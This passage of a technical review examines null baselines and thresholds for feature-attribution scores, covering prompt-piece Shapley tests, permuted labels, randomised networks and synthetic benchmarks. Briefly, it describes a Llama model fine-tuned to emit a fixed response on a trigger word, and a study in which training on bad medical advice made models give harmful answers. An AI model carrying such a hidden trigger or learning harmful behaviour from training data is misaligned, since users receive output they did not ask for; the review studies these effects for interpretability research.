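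Checking all 32 combinations would not improve the test. The noise would then have an exact Shapley value of zero by the dummy axiom, so only approximation errors could give it a nonzero score.

There may be a more basic problem. Vitale and colleagues write of exact scores, but they also report setting the sampling ratio to 0. In TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt explain, that setting uses only the prompts from which exactly one piece is missing. If $s_j$ is the similarity of the output when piece $j$ is missing, the score before normalisation is then

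$$a_j = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} s_k - s_j.$$

The filter guarantees that $s_j = 1$ for the noise, the highest possible similarity and therefore the lowest possible score. For example, if the similarity is 0.3 without the first piece, 0.7 without the second and 1 without the noise, the three scores are 0.55, −0.05 and −0.5. To bring these into the range from 0 to 1, a program could shift the scores so that the lowest is zero, or set negative scores to zero. Either way, the noise gets exactly 0. If Vitale and colleagues used this setting for the noise test, FeatureSHAP could hardly have failed it, because the filter and the score rely on the same comparison.

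Both the filter and the scores also need the model to give the same output whenever it gets the same prompt. When a model chooses its tokens at random, the output can change between runs, and even a token the model ignores can get a non-zero score. *llmSHAP* (2025) makes the general point that the principles behind the Shapley value are then no longer guaranteed to hold. Vitale and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next token, but acknowledge that this only partly removes the variation.

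### Subtracting an empty prompt

Another approach tries to remove the influence of the template from the model's internal activity. Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, fine-tuned language models to classify texts, for example as hateful or not. They found that the instructions surrounding each text left a strong trace in the internal representation of every token. To estimate this trace, they ran the prompt with its usual instructions but no text, which gives a vector $b$. They then subtracted it from the representation $h_t$ of each token:

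$$\hat h_t = h_t - b.$$

From the corrected representations, the method works out the main patterns, or modes, by which one token's representation turns into the next. A token scores high if the change it causes, $h_t - h_{t-1}$, points strongly along the five most important modes. The vector $b$ cancels in this change, since

$$(h_t - b) - (h_{t-1} - b) = h_t - h_{t-1}.$$

The correction therefore affects the scores only through the modes. It also assumes that the instructions add the same vector to every token, whatever the text contains.

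Joshi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring words with words that GPT-4.1 had labeled as important. Their method recovered 64% to 76% of the labeled words, depending on the model and data set, and Integrated Gradients recovered 57% to 66%. Principal component analysis, an older technique for finding patterns, was also applied to the corrected representations and recovered 60% to 74%. These comparisons don't isolate the benefit of the subtraction, and the classifier may not have used the words that GPT-4.1 labeled.

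The empty prompt doesn't produce a threshold for words either, and the method always returns the top 10 or 20. Joshi and colleagues do use the empty prompt to choose the layer of the network. They consider only layers whose representations have an average cosine similarity to $b$ below 0.25, a cutoff set by convention. Subtracting $b$ gives one correction and no distribution of null scores, but scoring meaningless texts inside the same instructions could turn the idea into a null baseline.

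### Comparing with other words in the prompt

Achara and colleagues compared the highest-scoring token in each question with 20 tokens drawn at random from the same question. They set each token's numerical representation to zero, one token at a time, and measured how much the gap between the upper and lower probability changed. On 100 medical exam questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the gap by 0.038 more than zeroing the average random token for SmolLM3-3B (95% interval 0.024 to 0.053), and by 0.045 more for Llama-2-7B (0.030 to 0.062).

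These results are good evidence that the ranking is better than chance on average, but they don't give a threshold for individual tokens. One could count how often the top token beats all 20 random ones, which a token exchangeable with them would do once in 21 times. But the random tokens come from the question itself, so some of them matter, and the top token can be drawn as its own control. A token that beats them all is therefore shown to matter more than most of the question, but one that doesn't may still matter.

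The random tokens also differ from the top token in the type of word. Removing a medical term usually changes the output more than removing a word like "the" or "of", so a ranking could show an advantage merely by putting medical terms above such words. Achara and colleagues say that they did not match the random tokens to the top token by meaning or position.

One property worth matching is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a token is, given the text before it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the token. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, show how much it can matter, although they score words in training data and not in prompts. They start from the finding that training a language model on bad medical advice can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. To find the words responsible, they score each token $i$ in the training answers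 by how much the training raised its log-probability:

$$a_i = \log p_i^{\text{after}} - \log p_i^{\text{before}} \;\le\; -\log p_i^{\text{before}}.$$

The limit on the right is the token's surprisal before training, and it holds because no probability can exceed 1. A token that already had a probability of 0.9 can score at most 0.11, while one with a probability of 0.01 can reach 4.6. The correlation of 0.68 between scores and surprisal in the Llama model is therefore unsurprising.

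Words that express certainty, such as "completely", "perfectly" and "safe", seemed especially important. Among the top 1% of tokens, their share of the attribution was 2.4 times their share of the text in Llama and 2.6 times in Qwen. Masud and Parvez then divided all tokens into five groups of similar surprisal and compared tokens only within each group. In Llama, words of certainty were still over-represented among the top tokens, by a median factor of 1.86. In Qwen, the factor fell to 1.10, and to 0.77 after a further adjustment for differences between whole answers. Surprisal therefore explained more of the initial result in Qwen than in Llama.

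Masud and Parvez did not match the random tokens to the high-scoring ones by surprisal in their main experiment. When they trained a small Llama model without learning from the highest-scoring 40% of tokens, 0.4% of its answers were harmful, compared with 8.6% after normal training and 8.0% when they left out a random 40%. But high-scoring tokens are harder to predict on average, so leaving them out removes more of what the model could learn than leaving out as many random tokens. One result suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Compared with leaving out random tokens, leaving out the high-scoring ones made the model 3.7 times worse at predicting words that express certainty but only 1.3 times worse at predicting medical terms (measured by perplexity). Masud and Parvez trained only once per condition and leave a control with matched surprisal to future work.

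Scores for prompt tokens have no such built-in limit, so they may follow surprisal less closely. Correlating the scores with surprisal, computed from the model's probabilities, would test this.

### Building a null sentence

Of these comparisons, only injected text provides null scores that could be used to compute a threshold, but Vitale and colleagues did not compute one. The averages they report are too coarse to give a good threshold. Since the scores can't be negative, at most 5% of them can reach 20 times their mean, which gives a threshold of 0.2 for Qwen 32B writing code and 0.98 for Qwen 3B summarising code. Hardly any real piece of a prompt could exceed 0.98. A percentile of the individual Noise Scores would be much more useful, ideally from prompts with the same number of pieces, because scores that add up to 1 shrink as the number of pieces grows.

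Whether to filter the prompts depends on the claim being tested. Filtered prompts give null scores for sentences that don't affect the full output, while unfiltered prompts give null scores for all sentences unrelated to the task, including those that distract the model. A developer who wants to know whether the model followed a requirement needs the unfiltered scores, because otherwise a requirement could pass the threshold merely by distracting the model.

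For either purpose, the null sentence should resemble the real one in several ways.

| Property to match | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|
| Number of tokens | Later text shifts by a different amount |
| Position in the prompt | The sentence affects more or fewer of the other tokens |
| Surprisal | The model may react to the sentence because it is odd |
| Type of text | Code or grammar breaks in a way that the real sentence would not cause |

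The nonsense sentences match the real requirements only in length, and the zebra sentences are far more surprising than any real requirement. Borrowed pieces are the better null because they also match the type of text, although they can still be out of place.

A developer could test one requirement in a prompt by placing 19 borrowed sentences of similar length and surprisal next to it, one at a time, and computing the scores for each version. The developer should then compare the requirement's score in the original prompt with the highest score among these null sentences, because outscoring only one of them is weak evidence. The comparison is approximate, since adding a sentence slightly changes how the total is divided. With six real pieces, the exact calculation takes 64 responses without any null sentence and 64 more for each of the 19, or 1,280 in total.

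Matching a null word too closely to the original can also make it relevant. In the review "The film was wonderful", the best fits in place of "wonderful" are words like "great" and "awful", which are as relevant to the reviewer's opinion as the original. A null word here would have to be neutral but about as predictable as "wonderful", such as "French", and someone has to decide that it is neutral before seeing its score.

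## Permuted labels and randomised weights

Null words, shadow features and knockoffs only work if they resemble the real inputs closely enough. The hospital can avoid this problem by leaving its 200 measurements unchanged and breaking the network's link to readmission instead. It can shuffle the readmission labels among the patients and train a new network, or it can give the network random weights without training it. Either way it gets a null model, a network with the same architecture that has learned nothing true about readmission.

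Training a network on permuted labels shows how high a measurement can score when any patterns between inputs and labels are due to chance. Randomising the weights instead gives the score that comes from the architecture, the attribution method and the inputs alone, without any training.

### PIMP

Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues published the best-known algorithm for permuted labels in 2010 and called it PIMP, for "permutation importance". They wanted to correct the bias of random forests towards columns with many distinct values. PIMP works as follows:

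1. Train the model on the real data and compute a global score for every feature.
2. Shuffle the target across the examples, leave the features alone, retrain the model and compute the scores again.
3. Repeat step 2, say 100 times, so that every feature has 100 null scores of its own.
4. Fit a distribution, such as a normal or gamma distribution, to each feature's null scores.
5. Take as the p-value the probability that this distribution produces a score at least as large as the real one.

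If no distribution fits, PIMP falls back on counting null scores, as the empirical p-value does.

Because PIMP compares each feature with its own null scores, a yes/no feature doesn't have to outscore continuous ones. Permuting the labels also preserves the correlations between features, which shadow features lose, so correlation inflates the null weights by the same factor as the accidental weights in the real model.

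Fitting a distribution to the null scores allows p-values far below 1/101, which the hospital needs if it corrects for 200 tests, but those p-values depend on the shape of the distribution's tail. A score five standard deviations above the mean has a p-value of 0.0000003 under a normal distribution. Under a mildly skewed gamma distribution with shape parameter 4, the p-value is 0.0005, which is above the Bonferroni limit of 0.00025. A standard goodness-of-fit test on 100 null scores would rarely distinguish the two distributions.

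Shuffling the labels makes every feature irrelevant at once, so PIMP tests whether a feature has any link to the target, not whether it adds information beyond the other features. In the earlier ridge example, the noisy copy $x_2$ had a weight of 0.225 although it added no information beyond $x_1$. With 1,000 patients and shuffled labels, the typical weight of $x_2$ would be about 0.039, so $x_2$ would easily pass the test.

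PIMP can also be too strict. In a linear model, the size of accidental weights is proportional to the standard deviation of the unexplained part of the target. If the relevant measurements explain 75% of the target's variance, this standard deviation is half that of the target. Shuffling leaves all of the variance unexplained, so the null weights are twice as large as the accidental weights in the real model.

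### MiMeNet and the microbe with one significant score

*MiMeNet* (Reiman, Layden and Dai, 2021) used shuffled data to set a threshold for a neural network. Its networks predict the amounts of 8,848 metabolites in the gut from the amounts of 201 microbes. The data came from 155 people, most of them with inflammatory bowel disease. Each microbe's contribution to a metabolite was scored by multiplying the network's weight matrices together. This product, like the similar one in DeepPINK, misses effects that rise on both sides of a minimum.

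They averaged these scores over 100 networks trained on the real data. For the null, they shuffled the samples so that microbes and metabolites no longer matched, trained more networks and averaged their scores into a single table. The threshold was the 97.5th percentile of the table's entries. They kept a microbe if the absolute value of its real score exceeded this threshold for at least one of the 6,857 metabolites that the networks predicted well. Of the 201 microbes, 163 passed.

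Their description of the percentile mentions no absolute value. If the null scores are signed and symmetric around zero, 2.5% of them lie above the threshold and another 2.5% lie below its negative, so 5% pass. The rule of keeping any microbe with one significant score then multiplies the error:

| Independent scores per microbe | Null microbes that pass, at 2.5% per score | At 5% per score |
|---|---|---|
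| 1 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10 | 22% | 40% |
| 100 | 92% | 99% |

A microbe's 6,857 scores are not independent, because they are all computed through the same hidden units. If they were independent, almost every irrelevant microbe would pass, yet 38 microbes failed. The published figures are not enough to determine how many of the 163 are false positives.

Averaging the null scores over different shuffles lowers the threshold further, because each shuffle produces different accidental correlations and these mostly cancel. The real networks all train on largely the same people, so averaging their scores doesn't remove an accidental correlation in that sample. Reiman and colleagues recommend ten rounds for the null, which would shrink the accidental part of the average to about a third of its size in a single round. If the scores are normally distributed and all their variation comes from the sample,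 more than half of an irrelevant microbe's scores would exceed a threshold that only 5% should exceed.

A better procedure would average the networks within each shuffle but keep the shuffles separate. It would record each microbe's largest absolute score across metabolites in every shuffle, then compare the microbe's real maximum with these null maxima. This accounts for the number of metabolites, but the user would still have to correct for testing 201 microbes.

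### Comparing a maximum with maxima

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* made a like-for-like comparison between its largest difference in activation and the largest from each of 200 shuffles. The researchers shuffled only the texts' group labels and left the language model unchanged, so they didn't have to retrain anything.

They also found that rescaling can invalidate such a test. When they divided the differences in each shuffle by their standard deviation across features, the maxima were larger with shuffled labels than with the real ones. This happened because shuffling shrinks the standard deviation as well as the differences. They therefore used the raw differences.

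The study's p-value below 0.005 comes from shuffling individual texts, so it doesn't rule out features that respond to a single prompt. The texts were answers to 20 introspective and 20 practical prompts, with 100 answers to each prompt. Suppose an internal feature has an activation of 100 on every answer to one introspective prompt and 0 on everything else. The group means then differ by 5. Shuffling individual answers spreads that prompt's answers over both groups and typically gives a difference of about 0.5, so 5 looks highly significant. Shuffling whole prompts would give 5 or −5 every time, so 5 would not be significant. Shuffling whole prompts is the better null for a claim about introspective prompts in general.

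The hospital has the same problem if some patients appear in several rows. It should then shuffle whole patients and not single admissions.

### Networks that memorise shuffled labels

A large network can memorise shuffled labels. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, trained networks to recognise from brain scans what a person was doing or feeling. They then shuffled the labels and trained new networks for 1,000 passes through the data, compared with at most 100 for the original networks.

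| Task | Accuracy on the shuffled training data | Accuracy on validation data | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat or social rejection | 94.9% | 55.3% | 50% |
| Five body movements | 76.0% | 22.5% | 20% |
| Four kinds of image | 84.0% | 17.5% | 25% |

A network that memorises labels has to use whatever details distinguish one example from the next, and it needs larger weights on noise than a network that has learned a real pattern. Suppose a linear model is trained on 200 independent measurements from each of 100 patients, and the target equals the first measurement exactly. If training starts from weights of zero and continues until the model fits every patient, the irrelevant measurements get weights of about 0.035. With shuffled labels, the model still fits every patient perfectly, but the typical weight is about 0.071. A threshold based on these null weights would be twice as high as it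 should be.

Early stopping can cause the opposite error. MiMeNet stops training when the error on held-out samples hasn't improved for 40 rounds, then restores the weights that gave the lowest error. With shuffled data, there is nothing to learn that would reduce this error, so the best weights usually come from near the start of training. If the null networks followed the same rule, they barely trained, and their scores mostly reflect their random initial weights.

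No stopping rule makes the real and null networks fully comparable, because only the real one has a pattern to learn. The hospital could train its null networks for as many passes over the data as the real one and report how well they fit their shuffled training labels. If the fit is nearly perfect, the null scores reflect memorisation. The hospital could also repeat the analysis with shorter training and see whether the same measurements pass the threshold.

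### The sanity checks of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made randomised networks well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They wanted to test whether attribution maps depend on the model at all, not to find a threshold. In one test, they replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original. In the other, they compared maps from a network trained on real labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If the maps stay the same, the method can't be describing what the network has learned.

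Plain gradient maps changed when the weights were randomised, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients backwards, produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised. Many readers concluded that a convincing map may show little more than the edges in the image.

Critics then questioned how the tests measure similarity, including whether they should ignore the sign of the scores. For example, if 20% of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, gradient times input gives every zero-valued pixel a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. For two linear networks with unrelated random weights, the rank correlation between the maps is 0.98 if signs are ignored, because the maps share the same zeros, but 0 on average if signs are kept. The same pair of maps can therefore pass or fail the test depending only on how signs are treated.

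Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the image tasks confounded the results. If the object takes up the same pixels that any network would respond to, similar maps are to be expected. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further objections. First, maps of pure noise score very well because they change completely every time. Second, randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact, so channels with strong activations are likely to keep contributing strongly, and even a perfect explanation should change only to a limited extent.

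Thomas and colleagues ran both tests on their brain-scan networks and measured similarity by mutual information. Their results show how little the verdicts carry over from one setting to another:

| Method | Maps change with random weights and shuffled labels | Finds the voxels the network relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | yes | no |
| Guided Backpropagation | yes | no |
| Guided GradCam | yes | no |
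| DeepLift SHAP | yes | yes |
| DeepLift | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | no | yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no |

Guided Backpropagation, the best-known method to fail in 2018, passed in this study. For the last column, Thomas and colleagues hid the highest-scoring voxels (the three-dimensional pixels of a scan) and measured how soon the network's accuracy fell to chance. Most methods that did well on this test failed the sanity checks.

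A method passed the sanity checks if its maps changed clearly more than DeepLift's, so the verdicts are relative and DeepLift itself could not pass. Mutual information measures any kind of dependence, including the input's influence on the size of the scores. This may have made methods that multiply by the input more likely to fail, though SmoothGrad, which doesn't, also failed.

The checks remain a minimum requirement, because a map that stays exactly the same when the weights change does not explain those weights. But the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods. Hedström and colleagues (2024) have proposed changes to the checks, one of which replaces the comparison of maps with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes after randomisation.

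### The dead-salmon test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which first appeared in December 2025, uses randomised networks to test the significance of any kind of explanation. The user picks a statistic $T$ that measures how good an explanation is, computes it for the real network, and repeats the same analysis on $B$ randomised networks. Comparing the real network's $T$ with the randomised networks' values gives an empirical p-value. With 20 randomised networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

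The experiments test probes, not input attributions. A probe is a simple model that predicts some property of a text from a language model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the language model represents that property. Each experiment compares probes on a trained network with probes on 100 randomised networks.

| Property | Network | Random part | Layers that beat the randomised networks |
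|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | all weights | none |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | all weights | only the middle ones |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | everything after the word embeddings | the final ones |

The sentiment probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained BERT, but so did probes on networks with random weights. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average of these vectors retains some information about which words the review contains. A probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that the vector for "awful" goes with a bad review, even though the network's weights encode nothing about sentiment.

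The gap between trained and random networks grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have made it significant, so this result doesn't show that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. The part-of-speech result needs the same caution, because individual words already carry much of the information and the test measures what training adds to it.

The third experiment kept the learned embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the first layer). They alone explained about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers increased it slightly. Random guessing would have been a far weaker baseline, because information already in the embeddings would have counted as the later layers' contribution.

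The paper's claim that "no dead salmon artifacts can remain" with fully random weights is too strong, because at a 5% significance level, up to 5% of networks that have learned nothing will still pass. More will pass if the user tests every layer and reports the best one.

### From probes to attributions

For attributions, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using as $T$ the correlation between the attribution scores and the actual effects of changing the inputs. This has an awkward consequence. In a linear model, gradient times input gives feature $i$ the score $w_i x_i$, and setting that feature to zero lowers the output by exactly $w_i x_i$. The correlation is therefore 1, but it is also 1 for every set of random weights. All the null values equal the real one, and the p-value is

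$$p = \frac{1 + B}{B + 1} = 1.$$

This statistic tests whether an explanation fits the trained network better than similar explanations fit random ones. A perfect explanation gets the highest possible p-value, because the method also explains random networks perfectly. The statistic therefore can't show whether the trained network's scores reflect anything the network has learned. It also gives no threshold for single features, because it yields only one number per network.

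The hospital might instead compare each measurement's score with its scores in untrained networks with random weights. But an untrained network often gives nearly the same output for every patient. If its predicted risk is 0.50 for the reference and 0.52 for a patient, the patient's Integrated Gradients scores add up to only 0.02. If the trained network's prediction rises from 0.20 to 0.80, its scores add up to 0.60. The trained network's scores will therefore tend to be much larger, and even the last digit of the file number could score higher than it does in the untrained networks.

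Dividing each network's absolute scores by their total would remove the difference in scale. But random weights aren't biased towards any measurement, so if all columns have the same spread, each measurement gets about 1/200 of the total on average. The hospital would then be testing whether a measurement gets clearly more than an equal share, which is close to the conventional cut-offs that null baselines are supposed to replace.

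Other null models keep more of the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several and recommends that researchers report which one they used, since each is used to answer a different question.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher real score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on permuted labels | inputs, architecture, training procedure | the feature is linked to the target |
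| All weights random | inputs, architecture | the score depends on training |
| Random layers, learned embeddings | also what the network learned about single words | the later layers contribute |
| One random block of layers | the rest of the trained network | that block contributes |
| Partly trained network | what the network learned early on | later training contributes |

Only permuted labels can help the hospital find which measurements are linked to readmission. With 99 shuffles, the hospital would train its network 99 more times. That is practical for a table of 200 measurements, but not for a large language model, which most users can't retrain even once. Randomising weights takes almost no time for a network of any size, which probably explains much of its appeal, but it can't be used to distinguish a relevant input from an irrelevant one that the network learned to use in training.

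## Tests in which the right answer is known

The hospital can't check its list of selected measurements, because nobody knows which of the 200 matter. Researchers therefore test how reliable attribution scores are on data they generate themselves, with some features linked to the target and others unrelated to it. They train a network on all the features and check how well the scores separate the two groups.

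An attribution method can select irrelevant features or miss relevant ones. The false discovery rate measures the first error, and recall, the share of relevant features that the method finds, reflects the second. A study needs both numbers, because a method that gives every feature a score of zero makes no false discoveries but also finds none of the relevant features.

Many benchmarks test only how a method ranks features, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a good list of relevant features. Suppose 20 of the 200 measurements are relevant by construction.

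| Ranking | Cut-off | Relevant features found | False discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 relevant features on top | after 50 | 100% | 60% |
| All 20 relevant features on top | after 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 18 relevant features in the top 20 | after 20 | 90% | 10% |

The flawed ranking gives the best list because its cut-off is in the right place. The people who designed the data know to cut after 20 features, but a user doesn't.

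When a planted feature gets a low score, the attribution method may have failed, or the network may never have learned the planted pattern. In the second case, the score is correct for the network and wrong only for the data. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by setting the network's weights by hand, or by applying the attribution method directly to the formula that generated the data. But both approaches leave out the accidental weights that come from training, which are the main reason a threshold is needed.

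### Inputs that the model should ignore

Yang and Kim (2019) built an early benchmark from photographs in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields. Each combination appeared in 1,000 images, so the scene could not be predicted from the object. A network trained to classify the scene was right 94.0% of the time with the objects and 95.5% without them. Given only the objects on a grey background, it was right 9.8% of the time, which is chance level.

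One of Yang and Kim's measures counts an error when a method gives the pasted object a higher score than it gave the patch of scene underneath. They compared the two scores partly because a map of zeros would pass any test that only required low scores. They found that some methods made such errors more often than others, and that the ranking of the methods depended on the measure. A pasted object can score lower than the scene it covers and still score well above zero, so the benchmark doesn't test a threshold.

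A model can also learn to use the same dog as a shortcut. When dogs appeared in every picture of a bamboo forest and in no other scene, removing them lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in all ten scenes, removing them lowered it only from 95% to 93%. Whether a high score for the dog is an error therefore depends on the training data.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, wrote the weights of small networks by hand. One of these networks has ten inputs and outputs a probability for each class. Some of the inputs add the same amount $c$ to the raw score $z_k$ of every class, and this amount cancels when the network turns raw scores into probabilities:

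$$\frac{e^{z_1 + c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + c}} = \frac{e^{z_1}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

These inputs are functionally null, so every method that satisfies the dummy axiom should give them zero. Six of the seven methods had no measurable error. The seventh, DeepLIFT, had an average error of 62.9, with a standard deviation of 80.5 over five trials. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which normalised the probabilities, although the original DeepLIFT paper recommends normalising the raw scores. Normalising the raw scores instead reduced the error to zero. A hospital that built a null baseline with the faulty version would have mistaken the bug's effects for noise in its network.

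Networks trained on the same data classified 94% of cases correctly, and all seven methods had small errors, between 0.001 and 0.007. Some of this error probably reflects a real effect of the irrelevant inputs on the network's output, because training rarely reduces that effect to exactly zero.

Lee and colleagues found much larger errors in their test for language models. They fine-tuned a small Llama model to give one fixed response whenever the prompt contained a trigger word, so the other words should get almost no attribution.

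| Method | Share of the attribution on the trigger word |
|---|---|
| Deleting one word at a time | 100% |
| Shapley value, sampled | 67% |
| LIME | 37% |
| KernelSHAP | 14% |
| Integrated Gradients | 4% |

In a prompt of 25 words, an equal share would be 4%. Lee and colleagues suspect that Integrated Gradients did badly because its path passes through points that are halfway between two words and meaningless to the model. Irrelevant words would get such high null scores here that even the trigger word might not stand out. With another version of the model that responded less reliably to the trigger, no method gave the trigger more than 8%. That result is harder to judge because this version may really have used the other words.

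A third test used networks trained to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When shapes and backgrounds were unrelated, a convolutional network had about 95% of its attribution inside the shape. When certain shapes usually appeared with certain backgrounds, the share fell to about 50% and the network was more accurate. It had learned to use the background as a shortcut, so the attribution there was not spurious in the functional sense.

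### A few signals among many irrelevant inputs

Passemiers and colleagues hid a ring-shaped pattern among random features and also tested other patterns. In XOR, the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is above 0.5, so neither feature is informative alone. Another data set combines the ring with XOR, and a fourth adds two features whose effects are roughly linear. All have 1,000 examples and between 2 and 2,048 features. A method's score is the share of the $p$ relevant features that it ranks in its top $p$.

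The published averages include easy cases with few or no irrelevant features, so even a random ranking does fairly well. When two of $m$ features are relevant, it places a fraction $2/m$ of them in the top two on average. This fraction is 100% for two features, 50% for four and 0.1% for 2,048, and its average over the 11 sizes is 18%. The first row of the table gives this chance level for each pattern.

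| Method | Ring | XOR | Ring and XOR | Ring, XOR and linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 18% | 18% | 20% | 25% |
| Integrated Gradients | 30% | 57% | 34% | 54% |
| DeepPINK | 21% | 34% | 21% | 48% |
| LassoNet | 35% | 82% | 45% | 64% |
| Random forest | 100% | 55% | 89% | 85% |

The random forest found both ring features at every size, while Integrated Gradients did only moderately better than chance. Trees have an advantage on the ring because a first split on either feature already separates the classes a little. On XOR, a first split on a relevant feature doesn't separate the classes, and the forest did no better than Integrated Gradients. LassoNet, a network with a penalty that removes whole features, did best on XOR.

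The attribution method hardly mattered. Ten methods applied to the same kind of network scored between 30% and 34% on the ring and between 55% and 58% on XOR. This suggests that the network was at fault, as does another experiment, in which Passemiers and colleagues trained the network on random features only, without stopping early. With 64 features it could fit the labels of all 1,000 examples, although there was nothing to learn. A network of this design with 64 inputs has $16 \times 64 + 305 = 1{,}329$ weights, more than the number of examples. Even after a 12-hour search for better settings on the larger data sets, the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions, was only about 0.57 for both the ring and XOR.

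DeepPINK did poorly on these tests, although it found at least 95% of the relevant features in its own simulations. This may be partly because the ring is symmetric around its centre, and symmetric effects can cancel in DeepPINK's score, as in the potassium example. Training was also unstable, and the scores differed from run to run. The instability disappeared when the researchers removed one of the two special layers at the front of the network. The knockoffs were not the cause, because the features in these four data sets are independent, which makes fresh random numbers valid knockoffs.

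These figures don't measure the performance of DeepPINK's threshold, which the benchmark did not use. At a target rate of 20%, the threshold selects either no features or at least five. With only two relevant features, at least 60% of any such selection would be wrong, so a correctly working threshold would have to select nothing most of the time. The hospital would then usually miss both relevant features, but it would rarely be given irrelevant ones.

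A fifth data set tests whether methods can separate causes from features that only correlate with the target. It has seven causal features, and Integrated Gradients ranked one of them in its top seven. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for the random forest, ranked two. The forest's AUROC was 0.75, so a model can predict fairly well while the highest attribution scores mostly go to features that don't cause the outcome.

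Passemiers and colleagues also used 11 real data sets, including Madelon, on which Boruta had found all 20 informative features. They trained a new random forest on each method's top 20 features and combined two measures of its accuracy into a score with a maximum of 1. The features chosen by a random forest scored 0.965, LassoNet's 0.950 and Integrated Gradients' 0.615. This test may favor features chosen by another forest, but LassoNet's score suggests that the bias is small. On most of the other data sets the methods hardly differed, because so many features were relevant that almost any selection predicted well.

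### Copies, pairs and parity

Passemiers and colleagues made most of their features independent of each other, but Raskutti and colleagues simulated ten mechanisms, several with correlated features. Each data set has 18 features, 12 of them pure noise, and 50, 500 or 5,000 examples, with seven repetitions. The study measures the share of total importance that each method gives to irrelevant features, separately for each sense of "irrelevant". A method that gave all 18 features equal importance would have a share of at least 67%. The study reports its results as colours in a chart instead of numbers and doesn't test a threshold.

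Raskutti and colleagues gave most of the methods the true function that generated the data, which no user has. Integrated Gradients, for example, explained that function and not a trained network. The exceptions were the methods based on prediction error, which used fitted tree models, and a score that comes from the splits of a decision tree. Any method that satisfies the dummy axiom gives the 12 noise features scores of exactly zero under the true function. The simulations can therefore show how methods treat correlated or interacting features, but not how large the scores of noise features become in a real network.

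One mechanism's formula uses three features and ignores a noisy copy of each. Scoring features by their correlation with the target gave the copies a lot of importance. Knockoffs gave them almost none, and separated them from the originals more clearly as the number of examples grew. Separating them takes a lot of data because correlation between features makes fitted weights less precise. At a correlation of 0.9, the hospital would need about five times as many patients to get the same precision as with uncorrelated features.

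Integrated Gradients also assigns the copies zero attribution here, because the formula doesn't contain them. With a trained network, it could easily assign them nonzero attribution, as in the earlier ridge example.

A method can also be too conservative about correlated features. MinShap, a variant of the Shapley value, scores a feature by its smallest contribution to any set of other features instead of its average contribution. It gave every feature in this data set a score of zero, including the relevant ones, so it made no false discoveries but had zero recall. A relevant feature adds little once its copy is present, and taking the minimum of many noisy estimates lowers the score further.

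In the redundant pairs, the formula uses both members:

$$f(x) = 3\sum_{k=1}^{3}\frac{x_{2k-1} + x_{2k}}{2}, \qquad x_{2k} = x_{2k-1} + \delta\,\varepsilon_k,$$

where $\varepsilon_k$ is random noise and $\delta$ controls how much the two members differ. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to both members, which is correct in the functional sense. Refitting the model without one feature gave hardly any importance to either, since the other member can replace it. The scores of the real features were then about as small as the errors in the scores of the noise features, and the signal disappeared.

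Raskutti and colleagues classify the second member of each pair as conditionally null, but knockoffs gave some of these members importance. This may not be an error. Unless $\delta$ is zero, the second member is only approximately conditionally null, because it reveals $\varepsilon_k$, which affects the target and is not contained in the first member. The causal label is also doubtful, because changing $x_{2k}$ in this formula would change the target. Labels for simulated data can therefore be wrong if the reasoning behind them is flawed.

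The parity mechanism works like XOR, with three pairs of features whose signs jointly determine the target, so correlation can't detect these features. MinShap again gave every feature zero. Refitting without a feature could in principle detect its effect, but the fitted trees did not learn the interactions well enough.

Methods that explained the true function did well on parity, but the success of partial dependence looks like an artefact. Partial dependence measures how the model's average output changes as one feature varies and all others keep their values. For a pair with the effect $-3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)\,\mathrm{sign}(x_2)$, the average over many examples doesn't change with $x_1$, because $x_2$ is positive and negative equally often. In a sample of 500, however, the signs of $x_2$ average about 0.045 above or below zero, which gives $x_1$ a tiny score. The noise features get exactly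 zero from the true formula, so all the importance falls on relevant features and the result looks perfect. In a trained network, accidental weights could easily be larger than this tiny score.

### Counting errors at a cut-off

Reynolds and Pan's *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (2025) comes closest to testing a threshold on a large trained network. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict the height of about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank from more than half a million genetic variants. They used separate experiments to measure recall, precision and consistency between runs.

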